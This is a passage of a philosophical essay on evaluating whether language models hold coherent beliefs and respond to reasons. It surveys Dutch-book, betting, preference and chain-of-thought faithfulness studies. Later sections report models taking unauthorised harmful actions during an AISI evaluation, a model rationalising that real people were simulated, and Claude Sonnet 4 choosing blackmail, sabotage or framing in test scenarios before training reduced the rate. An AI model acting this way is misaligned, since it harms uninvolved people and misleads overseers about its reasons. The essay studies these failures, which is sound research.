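Goldstein calls the third assumption semantic coherence. For example, a semantically coherent model gives "yes" the same probability after "Is A true?" as it gives "no" after "Is A not true?" A model could avoid inconsistent answers by giving up this property. Suppose it gives A and B probabilities of 0.4 each and "A or B" a probability of 0.8. Its most likely answers are "no", "no" and "yes", which contradict one another. It could avoid the contradiction by giving "no" a probability of 1 on the last question. Goldstein objects that this would make the model worse at predicting text, since people who accept A usually accept "A or B". This is a good objection for base models, but developers who fine-tune a model can reward consistent answers even if that makes its predictions worse.

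The assumption of lasting uncertainty is the most doubtful. The casino example works only if the model gives its leading hypothesis a probability below one half. Goldstein argues that training keeps probabilities spread out, because text is varied and developers penalise extreme predictions. But reinforcement learning can reward one answer over all the others, and there is no obvious reason why it would keep probabilities spread out. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, although models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did. A model may be less certain about tomorrow's share prices than about such questions. Still, the claim that language models can *never* be ideally rational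 seems too strong if it depends on how undecided they happen to be.

#### Calculating an average first

A model might also escape by averaging over its hypotheses before it answers. Goldstein considers a version in which the network resolves its uncertainty in its inner layers and is then certain of its answer. He rejects it for the same reason as before, that training discourages certainty.

This reply is much weaker for models that reason in writing. Goldstein accepts that a model can be certain of an answer that follows from its earlier ones. A model that has just written "0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% =" is in the same position, and could be just as certain of 21%. If it does the same for B and for "A or B" in other conversations, its answers will be 21%, 25% and 46%, and the Dutch book no longer works, even though the model is still predicting the next word.

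The escape works only if the model starts each conversation with the same hypotheses and weights. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* gives some evidence on whether models do this. Two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, each wrote several separate passages of reasoning about the same case and were asked for a probability several times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage the model was continuing. Calculation therefore removes the source of incoherence that Goldstein identified, but a model that considers different possibilities each time can still give answers that don't fit together. In Potash's tests, such gaps were small for the best models.

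### Remembering earlier choices

Goldstein concedes that answers within one conversation could in principle be coherent. He compares this to resolute choice, a theory on which people should make choices that fit their earlier ones, even if they now prefer something else. Suppose a resolute chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Once she has openly chosen A over B and B over C, she will also choose A over C, so nobody can drain her money through a cycle of trades.

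If a person bets coherently only when she remembers her earlier bets, it is unclear whether her preferences have become coherent or her memory is just overriding them. The same question arises for a language model, and a tester could look at what happens when the model's earlier commitment isn't written down. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game like Twenty Questions, in which the model must secretly pick an item from a list and stick to it while answering yes-or-no questions. A model could answer every question without contradicting itself and still have no particular item in mind, since several items may fit the answers so far. Its coherence would then depend entirely on the record of the conversation.

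### Coherent beliefs inside an incoherent speaker

Another reply is that the model's beliefs are inside the network and might be coherent even if its answers aren't. Goldstein responds by imagining someone trapped inside a language model who controls only its next-token probabilities. Her friends try to work out what she believes from the bets she accepts, but they can't, because the bets are incoherent. She might choose bets whose first letters spell "help", but she can't avoid the Dutch book.

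If you control the probabilities, you can put nearly all the probability on $21, $25 and $46. Only a rule against confident answers would stop you, so the story depends on the same assumption that uncertainty lasts.

Goldstein's objection that a model's internal states produce outputs without desires is more serious. He adds that next-token probabilities can't also measure how attractive an action is. The probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, but the value of getting one of two prizes lies between their values. An even chance of $10 or $20 is worth about $15, not $30.

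This shows that next-token probabilities aren't expected values, but earlier parts of the network might still calculate expected values. Goldstein allows that a model could develop credences and utilities deep inside the network and use them to set its next-token probabilities. Whether a particular model does anything like this depends on what it learned, so it makes sense to look at how models choose.

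### How much money a bettor could take

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, based a measurement on de Finetti's result. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a company's shares and split the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. In separate conversations, they asked each model 14 questions about the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges. They treated the answers as prices and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked.

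In one bad case, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A bettor could stake a third of a dollar on each of the three bets and be certain to make about 1.1 cents.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. A forecaster could get a perfect score for coherence without being accurate, for example by being certain that every share would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. The profits measure incoherence in the models' answers, and Andrews and Sarkar don't claim that those answers reveal what the models believe.

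Most of their further experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked it all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished, as Goldstein's point about single conversations would suggest. But averaging five answers to each question helped very little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. Goldstein's explanation doesn't fit this result well. If the model were divided between hypotheses, its sampled answers to each question should have varied. Instead, it gave stable answers that conflicted across questions.

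Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent. Coherence fell most when the person said they felt optimistic, or guessed 70% while admitting the guess was uninformed. Those two notes might count as weak evidence about the shares, but no evidence justifies answers that contradict one another.

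### Betting against one's own beliefs

To construct a Dutch book, researchers calculate bets from a model's stated probabilities. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, instead let the models place the bets themselves. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Researchers took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's credence in two ways, from its next-token probabilities and by asking it to state a number. In another prompt, they gave the model $100 and the current market probability and told it to bet in line with its own estimate. If the market probability is 45.4% and the model's credence is 55.4%, it should bet on "yes". The best amount depends on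 what the model is trying to maximise. In one version of the prompt, they told it to maximise the logarithm of its money, which makes the right bet about $18.30.

Each model bet on the side its credence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. Poor arithmetic can't explain this for the stronger models, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly when the bet was on a fair coin at a clearly wrong price.

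The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the models saw the market price only when they placed their bets. Suppose a model's credence is 30% and the market price is 45%. If the model moves halfway towards the market price, it should still bet on "no", so deference alone wouldn't produce a mismatch. But the prompt also told the model to form its own estimate, and a fresh estimate of 50% would make "yes" the right bet. The published example of the prompt illustrates the calculation with an estimate ten points above the market price and a bet on "yes", which could have influenced the answer. The bets were fairly stable, since each model usually picked the same side under two different instructions about what to maximise. They may have fitted beliefs that the models formed while betting, but not the ones that Pal and colleagues had measured.

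Pal and colleagues also tested how the models revised their beliefs, using medical records from a study of diabetes. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements and recorded its credence that the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and recorded its credence again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second credence should have been. The second credence typically differed from this value by about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, which did best, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second credence predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite being based on more information.

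These gaps probably overstate the problem. The models had to answer with a single letter, and their credences were taken from next-token probabilities, which other studies have found unreliable. Estimating the probability of a whole set of blood tests is also very hard. The finding that extra information made predictions worse doesn't depend on those estimates, but it does depend on the single-letter answers.

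In a third test, a user told the model, without giving a reason, that its answer was wrong. A model should keep its answer more often when its confidence in that answer is higher. GPT-4o mostly did, scoring 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more likely to give up its answers when its confidence was higher.

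### Could the reported belief lie behind the choice?

To say what a model should have bet, Pal and colleagues had to assume what it was trying to achieve. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to test beliefs against choices without knowing how good or bad the model considers each result. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked in one conversation how likely a disease was. In another, the model could diagnose the disease, rule it out, or decline to decide. They then asked whether a nearly rational agent that really had the reported credences could have made the same choices. (A nearly rational agent usually picks what it values most but sometimes doesn't.) They proved that there could be such an agent only if two conditions hold:

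- **Sufficiency.** Once we know the reported credence, the choice tells us nothing more about whether the patient has the disease.
- **Monotonicity.** As the reported credence rises, the choices shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient has the disease.

Suppose a model reports a 20% chance of disease for each of a hundred patients but diagnoses the disease in ten of them. If those ten have the disease much more often than the other ninety, the model was using information that its reports left out.

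Yamin and colleagues tested four models (Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning) on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, but some failures were small. Adding the model's choice to its reported credence made predictions of the disease about 5% more accurate on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and about 15% for Llama. The models did better on the monotonicity test. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and only Llama on the fever task clearly failed.

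A failure of sufficiency doesn't prove that a model has one belief for reporting and another for acting, because rounding could also cause the failure. If the model's credence is 18% for one patient and 22% for another, it might report 20% for both and diagnose only the second. The test also assumes that the agent cares only about its action and whether the patient is ill. An agent that honestly underestimated the risk for elderly patients, but took extra care with them for other reasons, could fail too. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass the test.

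*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* allows for imprecise reports by treating every answer as a noisy sign of one underlying credence. For each of 1,500 cases, the researchers gave models three prompts about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision. The cases involved kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. From a model's answers to some of the prompts, the researchers inferred a single number for each case and used it to predict the model's other answers. For the most capable models, the number ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability did over 90% as well as all the other answers together.

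They also described the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability is above one third, told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet at 2 to 1. To maximise its expected score, it should act at the same credence each time. Weaker models often required a higher credence when the decision was a bet, while the strongest models were largely consistent. The paper doesn't call the weaker models irrational for this, since a cautious agent might reasonably dislike gambling.

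These results are more encouraging than those of Pal and colleagues, partly because the best models were newer and partly because the standard was easier to meet. A model whose choices follow its stated probabilities can be very predictable and still act at the wrong probability. For example, the coding agent might be told to release the app only when the risk of a crash is below 5%, but always release it when it states a risk of 15%. An observer could predict those releases perfectly, but they wouldn't fit both the agent's stated belief and its instructions.

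### Are preferences consistent?

Economists test preferences by looking at what people buy. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing AI systems the same way. Suppose the coding agent has $10 to spend on trial runs of the app. When a run on a phone costs $1 and a run on a tablet costs $2, it buys two phone runs and four tablet runs. It could have had four phone runs and two tablet runs for $8, so it seems to prefer what it bought. Then the prices switch, and it buys four phone runs and two tablet runs, although its earlier choice would now have cost $8.

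If the agent always prefers more runs to fewer, no set of preferences explains both purchases. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat gives the exact conditions under which purchases are free of such conflicts. On a common index of the conflict, which has a maximum of 1, the agent scores 0.8 because in each purchase it passed over the bundle it chose in the other, which would have cost 80% of its budget.

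Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average in choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others, higher than people scored in similar experiments. But they offered it only two goods at a time and relatively few budgets. An agent could also score a perfect 1 by always spending half its money on each good, without considering what the goods were for. Wen (2025) later found that giving a model a role, such as "biotechnology expert", made its choices much less consistent. Andrews suggests keeping the role the same throughout a test, since it isn't clear that an economist and a biotechnologist should want the same things.

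In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues made the bolder claim that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating the biases in their training. They elicited models' preferences, calculated utilities from them, and used the utilities to study, for example, the models' political values and the rates at which they would trade one good for another. Andrews takes the main result to be that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and adds that some of the models' goals were unappealing.

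By contrast, Tak and colleagues (2026), whose results Andrews also summarises, found widespread violations when they tested these axioms, including transitivity and independence. (Independence requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it when the same chance of a third option is added to both.) Models that used more tokens for reasoning did substantially better, so the conflicting results may partly reflect differences in how much the models reasoned before choosing.

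Utilities can also fit a model's choices well overall even when its preferences are incoherent. If Goldstein's model sampled its answers, it might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. The best-fitting utilities would rate all three options equally and predict 50% for each choice. That ten-point error would hardly affect the average fit over hundreds of options, but the model's preferences would still form a cycle. A tester who wants to know whether preferences are transitive should therefore look for cycles directly and check that they reappear when the questions are repeated.

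### Judging that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

Akrasia is a clash between what an agent intends and what it believes it ought to do. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* presents a benchmark that tests for mismatches of this general kind by pairing questions about a model's opinions and values with questions about what it would do. Cases in which a model acts are stronger evidence, because a model may not do what it says it would.

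One such case comes from a security evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that models took unauthorised actions against real people uninvolved in the evaluation, though no real-world harm resulted. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently took the harmful action even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the action would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

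This may not be akrasia, although it looks like it. Saying that an action would harm real people comes close to saying that one ought not to do it, but isn't quite the same. More importantly, Järviniemi and colleagues found that while working on the task, the model often reasoned that the people were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. If it believed this when it acted, its action fitted its belief, and the fault was in the belief. If it formed the belief because doing so let it proceed with the task, the fault resembles wishful thinking.

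The judgement and the action may also have belonged to different subjects. If each conversation has its own agent, one agent called the action harmful and another performed it, which is no more akratic than two people disagreeing. That may not excuse the model, though, since we don't excuse people who judge an action wrong at lunch and do it in the evening just because the judgement is no longer on their minds. If a model's weights reliably lead it to condemn an action when asked and to perform it when working, something about the trained model is badly integrated, whatever we say about each conversation, and this matters to a company deciding whether to use it.

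To find out whether a particular agent is akratic, an evaluator could pause it just before it acts and copy the conversation. In some copies she would ask whether the agent ought to take the next step, and in the others she would let it continue. All the copies would share the same instructions, files and reasoning up to the pause, so if most of the first group said no and most of the second took the step, a difference in earlier context couldn't explain the mismatch.

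Her question might still have prompted a judgement that the agent would not otherwise have made. She could check for this by letting the questioned agents continue too. Many of them would probably stop, which would suggest that the agents she didn't question had failed to consider the matter. But if an agent sincerely says that it ought not to take the step, and then takes it in the same conversation without changing its mind, it is akratic whether we assess the conversation or the trained model.

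## Judging whether a system responds to reasons

An agent whose beliefs, credences and choices all fit together can still ignore its evidence. Suppose the coding agent has a credence of 0.9 that the new version of the app is safe, and then reads reports that it crashes on half of the trial users' phones. For no good reason, the agent thinks such reports are just as likely if the app is safe as if it isn't, with a probability of 0.3 either way. By Bayes' rule, its new credence should be

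(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.9

So it changes nothing and releases the app. It has followed Bayes' rule exactly, and its choice fits its belief. The fault is in the 0.3s, which nothing it has read supports. A test that only compares the agent's attitudes with one another can't detect that fault. An evaluator who thinks rationality involves responding to possessed reasons has to compare the attitudes with the evidence and ask whether the evidence influenced them at all.

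### Having a reason and acting for it

Suppose three copies of the agent read the crash reports, which give each a strong reason to run more tests. The first releases the app untested. The second runs the tests, but only because its standard plan for Mondays includes them. The third runs them because the app keeps crashing. The second copy does what the reports support, but only by luck, since it would have done the same if the reports had shown no crashes.

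Only the last copy bases its decision on the reports. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) notes that merely having good reasons doesn't seem to make a belief fully justified, because the believer must also hold it on the basis of those reasons. Knowing what an agent bases its decision on also helps an evaluator predict what the agent will do. The copy with the Monday plan will probably skip the tests on Tuesday, however bad the reports are.

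The reports can help cause an agent's decision without the agent basing its decision on them. Suppose the reports are so long that they push an earlier instruction, "skip the tests this week", out of the agent's context. The agent then runs the tests because of the reports, but an equally long weather forecast would have had the same effect. Causal theories of basing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes them, therefore require the reason to cause the belief in an appropriate way, and it is hard to say which ways are appropriate. The main alternative, the doxastic theory, requires roughly that the thinker believe that the reason supports her belief.

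### Reasoning as following a rule

Reasoning is the most familiar way of basing one attitude on others. Broome's *Practical Reasoning and Inference* gives an example in which you believe that platypuses lay eggs, and that if they do, they aren't mammals. These beliefs cause you to believe that platypuses aren't mammals. For Broome, this process is reasoning only if you derive the new belief from the old ones by applying a rule, in this case the rule that leads from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*. The conclusion is false, but the mistake is in the second belief, not in the reasoning.

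Reasoning can also end in an intention. If you intend to go to a conference and learn that you can't go without registering in advance, you may form the intention to register. "I shall attend the conference" could be the content of an intention or of a belief, and the two lead to different conclusions. Broome's rules therefore apply to pairs, each consisting of a content and a type of attitude:

from ⟨*p*; intention⟩ and ⟨if *p* then *q*; belief⟩ derive ⟨*q*; intention⟩

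He adds that English often doesn't mark the difference. When the coding agent writes "I will release the new version today", it could be expressing an intention or making a prediction. An evaluator has to know which it is before she can tell what should follow.

Saying that reasoning follows rules doesn't yet separate it from other causal processes, because we also need to know what following a rule is. Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, suggests that you follow a rule when you act on a disposition both to respond in a certain way and for that response to seem right to you. If you answer "125" when someone asks for 68 + 57, the answer seems right, and you accept that checking might show it to be wrong. If you pick 125 as a random number, there is nothing to check. Seeming right, in this sense, is not a feeling but involves being disposed to give up the answer if it no longer seems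 right when you check it.

On this account, artificial systems could in principle reason. Broome discusses only conscious reasoning, but he allows that unconscious reasoning probably exists. An evaluator could also look for the disposition he describes by showing a model several of its own calculations, some correct and some secretly altered, and asking it to check them all. A model that withdraws the altered answers and keeps the others has something like the openness to correction that Broome requires.

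Repeated checks could also reveal what kind of mistake a model makes. Broome distinguishes following a rule incorrectly from following an incorrect rule, such as one that leads from *q* and "if *p* then *q*" to *p*. A mistake in applying a rule should usually disappear when the model checks its work, while a conclusion that comes from an incorrect rule will keep seeming right. Someone who reasons by an incorrect rule may respond very poorly to her evidence, so showing that a system reasons doesn't show that it responds correctly to reasons.

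### The taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night and that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet. He thinks that anyone who reasons to a belief must also take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. He calls this the taking condition. It would explain why inferring seems to be something people do rather than something that happens to them.

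McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, set out several problems, of which the best known is a regress that goes back to Lewis Carroll. It arises if taking is a belief that works as a further premise:

1. She believes that it rained, and that if it rained, the streets are wet.
2. To infer that the streets are wet, she must also believe that these two premises support that conclusion.
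3. If this belief is a third premise, she must believe that all three premises support the conclusion.
4. That belief is a fourth premise, and so on without end.

She would need infinitely many beliefs to work out that she should wear boots. One could reply that the belief helps her apply a rule rather than serving as a premise. McHugh and Way answer that accepting a general rule isn't the same as taking these particular premises to support this conclusion. She would apparently have to infer the second from the first, which restarts the regress. They also point out that children and animals seem able to reason without the concept of support.

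The regress seems a convincing objection to the idea that taking is an additional belief that acts as a premise, but it doesn't rule out a less demanding kind of taking. Broome thinks that if you are disposed to believe the conclusion when you believe the premises, and disposed to find this right, you implicitly take the premises to support the conclusion. In *Recent Writings on Reasoning* (2021), he accordingly holds that reasoning requires following a rule but not a belief linking premises to conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that the built-in rules that inferences follow are enough for implicit taking. Melis, in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* (2026), proposes an unreflective notion of taking in an account of inference that covers both humans and other animals.

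If implicit taking is enough, a model can base a decision on reports without writing "these reports support a delay." Writing that sentence wouldn't be enough, because it might not influence what the model does next. Judging whether the model responds to reasons therefore requires examining how its conclusions depend on its premises.

Broome also denies that a reasoner must think of anything as a reason. A person can follow the childish rule of not stepping on the lines in the pavement without believing that she has any reason to avoid them. His view makes it easier to attribute reasoning to animals and machines, but it doesn't show that they can respond to reasons in every sense philosophers care about.

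### Can a machine have reasons?

In the 2026 doctoral dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff argues that AI systems can respond to moral reasons only to a very limited extent. On Graff's account of reasons, which draws on Wittgenstein, neither current nor foreseeable AI systems have moral reasons, because they don't share in our "form of life". A system without moral reasons might still respond to the morally relevant features of a situation, but Graff doubts that we can trust it to do so across a wide range of situations. People notice these features through a skill that nobody has written down as rules, and Graff thinks AI systems lack it. Graff allows that systems we can trust to respond to these features may be feasible in limited domains.

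Graff also objects to explaining an AI system's outputs by its motivating reasons, the considerations for which it produced them. Eva Schmidt, Kevin Baum and Timo Speith disagree. According to the programme of *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), a Utrecht University workshop where Schmidt presented their work, they argue that such explanations can faithfully describe what drives a system's outputs and are not just convenient fictions. They could be right even if Graff's doubt about moral reasons is justified. A chess program might move its queen because a bishop was attacking it, even if no moral reason has ever applied to the program.

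#### Responsibility for what one says

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a sceptical conclusion by way of responsibility. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a judgement means taking on a commitment in front of other people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can make such a commitment.
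3. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for its outputs.
4. So machines don't assert anything, and their outputs don't by themselves give anyone a reason to believe or do anything.

On one view, AI is like a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but the parrot hasn't described anything. It isn't committed to the claim that the thing is coloured, or to denying that it is green. On this view, others can rely on a machine's output only if a person with suitable standing vouches for the machine, and that person can't escape responsibility for a wrong output by saying "the machine said so".

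Sparrow and Flenady defend the third premise by arguing that responsibility requires the possibility of remorse and punishment, and that we couldn't recognise remorse in something without an expressive face or body. They add that their argument works on any account that denies that machines are responsible. Fleig-Goldstein (2025), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, rejects the premise, holding that an AI system can be accountable if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. On this view, having such a commitment means being able to change how one thinks to keep performing as well as possible when one's internal resources change.

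The step from moral to intellectual responsibility also seems weak. Suppose a mathematician is incapable of remorse but withdraws a theorem whenever someone finds a gap in its proof. It would be strange to deny that she asserts anything. Brandom's example of an empty assertion is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. Sparrow and Flenady similarly remark that ChatGPT could report that red things aren't green but couldn't stop at a red light. An agent that writes "the tests failed" and then cancels the release acts on what it wrote, so the contrast is weaker for such an agent than for a chatbot. Sparrow and Flenady could still be right about who should answer for a machine's mistakes, but that is a different question from whether the machine based its output on evidence.

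In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's theory to defend the opposite conclusion, that an AI system belongs among reasoners if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. Marchettoni argues that the complexity of neural networks doesn't disqualify them. But current chatbots will give a reason for almost anything on request, so giving reasons is good evidence that a system is playing the game only if those reasons also affect what it later concludes and does.

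#### Reasons without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a system could respond to moral reasons even if it had no experiences. Semler divides this capacity into three abilities:

- **Sensitivity:** the agent can identify the features of a situation that matter morally.
- **Recognition:** it treats those features as counting for or against an action.
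- **Regulative control:** it adjusts its decision to the reasons, and would have decided differently if the reasons had been different.

Suppose Aleks can take a short path home that would injure a bystander, or a longer, safe one. He shows sensitivity if he notices that the bystander would get hurt, and recognition if he treats this as a reason against the short path. If he has regulative control, he would take the short path if the bystander moved away. None of this seems to require that Aleks feel anything. People often learn that someone is in pain by being told, and they sometimes make moral decisions without feeling moved by the reasons on either side.

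Semler argues that responding to a reason doesn't require feeling its pull, even though humans usually do feel it. If we found out that a person had made a long series of thoughtful moral decisions without any feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. This argument is persuasive about the three abilities, but it shows only that a non-conscious system *could* have them. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, goes further and claims that current reasoning models are already weakly responsive to reasons. Weak responsiveness is a low bar as the term is usually used in debates about free will. It requires only that the agent would act differently in at least one situation because it had good reason to.

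### Changing one thing at a time

Semler's regulative control suggests a test. An evaluator changes a relevant consideration and checks that the answer moves in the right direction, then changes an irrelevant one and checks that it stays put. Suppose she writes four versions of a crash report, varying the share of phones that crash and whether the title is in capitals. She gives each version to the coding agent 100 times and counts how often it delays the release:

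| Share of phones that crash | Title in capitals | Ordinary title |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 delays | 50 delays |
| 1% | 60 delays | 20 delays |

The higher crash rate adds 30 delays with either title, so the agent responds to it, but the capitals add 40 at either crash rate. Suppose that in all 90 delays in the top left cell, the agent writes that it is delaying because of the crashes. With an ordinary title it would have delayed only about 50 times, so about 40 of those delays depended on the capitals, which it never mentioned.

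Capitals might be a reason to delay, because people use them for urgent matters. The evaluator has to decide here what counts as a reason for what, which a coherence test doesn't require. She could settle this case by telling the agent that the software capitalises titles at random. If the capitals still add 40 delays, those delays can't be a response to evidence of urgency.

An agent can take a reason into account even if varying that reason doesn't change its answer. If the law also forbids releasing the app that day, the agent may consider the crashes and still delay the release whatever the crash rate. The evaluator would have to remove the legal obstacle before varying the crash rate. An answer can also change without the agent responding to the reason being tested, as the example of the long reports shows. Replacing the reports with equally long but irrelevant text would show whether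 their length caused the change.

A three-line script that delays the release whenever the crash rate exceeds 10% would pass this test. The evaluator can make the test harder by presenting the same reason in unfamiliar forms, such as an angry phone call or a photograph of a frozen screen. She can also add facts that weaken the reason. For example, if every crash happened on a phone last sold in 2015, the agent has less reason to delay the release. The script would fail most of these variations. The variations also help test Graff's claim that AI systems lack the skill of seeing what matters, because a system with that skill should succeed in cases that no rule-writer anticipated.

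### The stated reason and the one that drove the choice

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons that models gave with the considerations that best explained their choices. They asked models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence. The model picked an option and then named the attribute that mattered most, for example "A. Safety."

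Freedman and Toni used 400 problems for each theme to estimate how much weight a model gave each attribute. They coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1, subtracted option B's level from option A's to get a difference *d*, and fitted the equation

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + β₃*d*₃ + β₄*d*₄

The table works through an invented case, with β₀ set to zero.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
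|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Medium | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety | Medium | High | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Durability | High | Low | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Adherence | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.7, which gives a probability of about 0.85 that the model chooses drug A. Efficacy contributes most, so it counts as the driver of the choice. If the model chooses A and gives durability as its reason, the stated reason doesn't match the driver, even though durability contributes almost as much.

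The researchers tested four families of models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each with and without extended reasoning, on 100 new problems per theme. The equations predicted 80% of the choices, but the attribute named in the model's output matched the driver only 61% of the time. That is not far above what guessing could achieve, since at most three of the four attributes could favour the chosen option. The match was no better when the researchers asked the same model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was.

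Some of the mismatches were close calls like the one in the table. When the top two contributions were closest, the stated attribute differed from the driver of the observed choice 42% of the time, compared with 11% when they were furthest apart. But some mismatches mattered. In 314 mismatches, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from both options to see whether the choice changed. Removing the driver changed it 59% of the time, while removing the stated attribute changed it only 36% of the time. Setting the attribute to "medium" for both options instead of removing it gave similar results, so the effect didn't come only from missing information.

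The models did well when an irrelevant attribute, either packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border, replaced durability. They named it in at most 0.3% of cases, and it drove their choice in under 2%. They were less consistent when the presentation changed. Each problem appeared in four versions, with different orders and labels, and the model answered each version three times. Two answers to the same problem agreed on the choice only 73% of the time. Some of that disagreement is random variation between samples, so the figure doesn't show how much the order and labels mattered.

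Extended reasoning seems to have helped in some model families. For both GPT models and Qwen, the stated attribute matched the driver more often with reasoning than without it on all three themes. GPT-5-nano's rate on software rose from 37% to 55%. Ministral's rate fell on every theme, but its two settings were separately trained versions of the model, so reasoning may not have been the cause.

The results are good evidence that the choices depended on relevant considerations, which basing requires, and that the models' reports of those considerations were often wrong. They don't show that the models weighed the considerations correctly, because Freedman and Toni chose problems with no single right answer. Freedman and Toni also used a simple equation to infer what drove the choices. Because it only adds up the contributions of the considerations, it would miss a case where safety affects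 a model's choice only when efficacy is low.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Naming one attribute after a choice differs from writing out a chain of thought before it. For longer explanations, Freedman and Toni cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a model's stated reasoning can be only loosely connected to what drove its choice.

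More recent work on models' internal activity suggests one reason for this. Sekatskaya describes research in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found an internal workspace in advanced models. The models used this workspace for complex problems with several steps, but not for routine processing, and its contents influenced what they wrote afterwards. Sekatskaya thinks this shows that something functionally like deliberation happens before the model produces text. Whether or not "deliberation" is the right word, this processing needn't appear in the chain of thought.

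An evaluator should therefore ask whether a chain of thought influences the answer and whether it mentions every important influence on the answer. To test the first, she could stop the coding agent after it writes "half of the phones crash", change "half" to "none", and let it continue. If it still delays the release just as often, that line probably had little influence. If it now releases the app, the line mattered, but the chain could still be incomplete. The agent that responded to capitals might pass this test, because the crash rate was one of its reasons. She would have to change the title to find the influence it left out.

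### Training with explanations

Developers can try to teach a model the reasons for acting well instead of just the actions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at Anthropic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

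Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then produced new examples by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and act transparently, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still declined every time, but its responses discussed its ethics and values more. The best of these datasets reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger version to about 1%. Datasets trimmed to equal numbers of examples gave similar results, so the difference didn't come from the amount of data.

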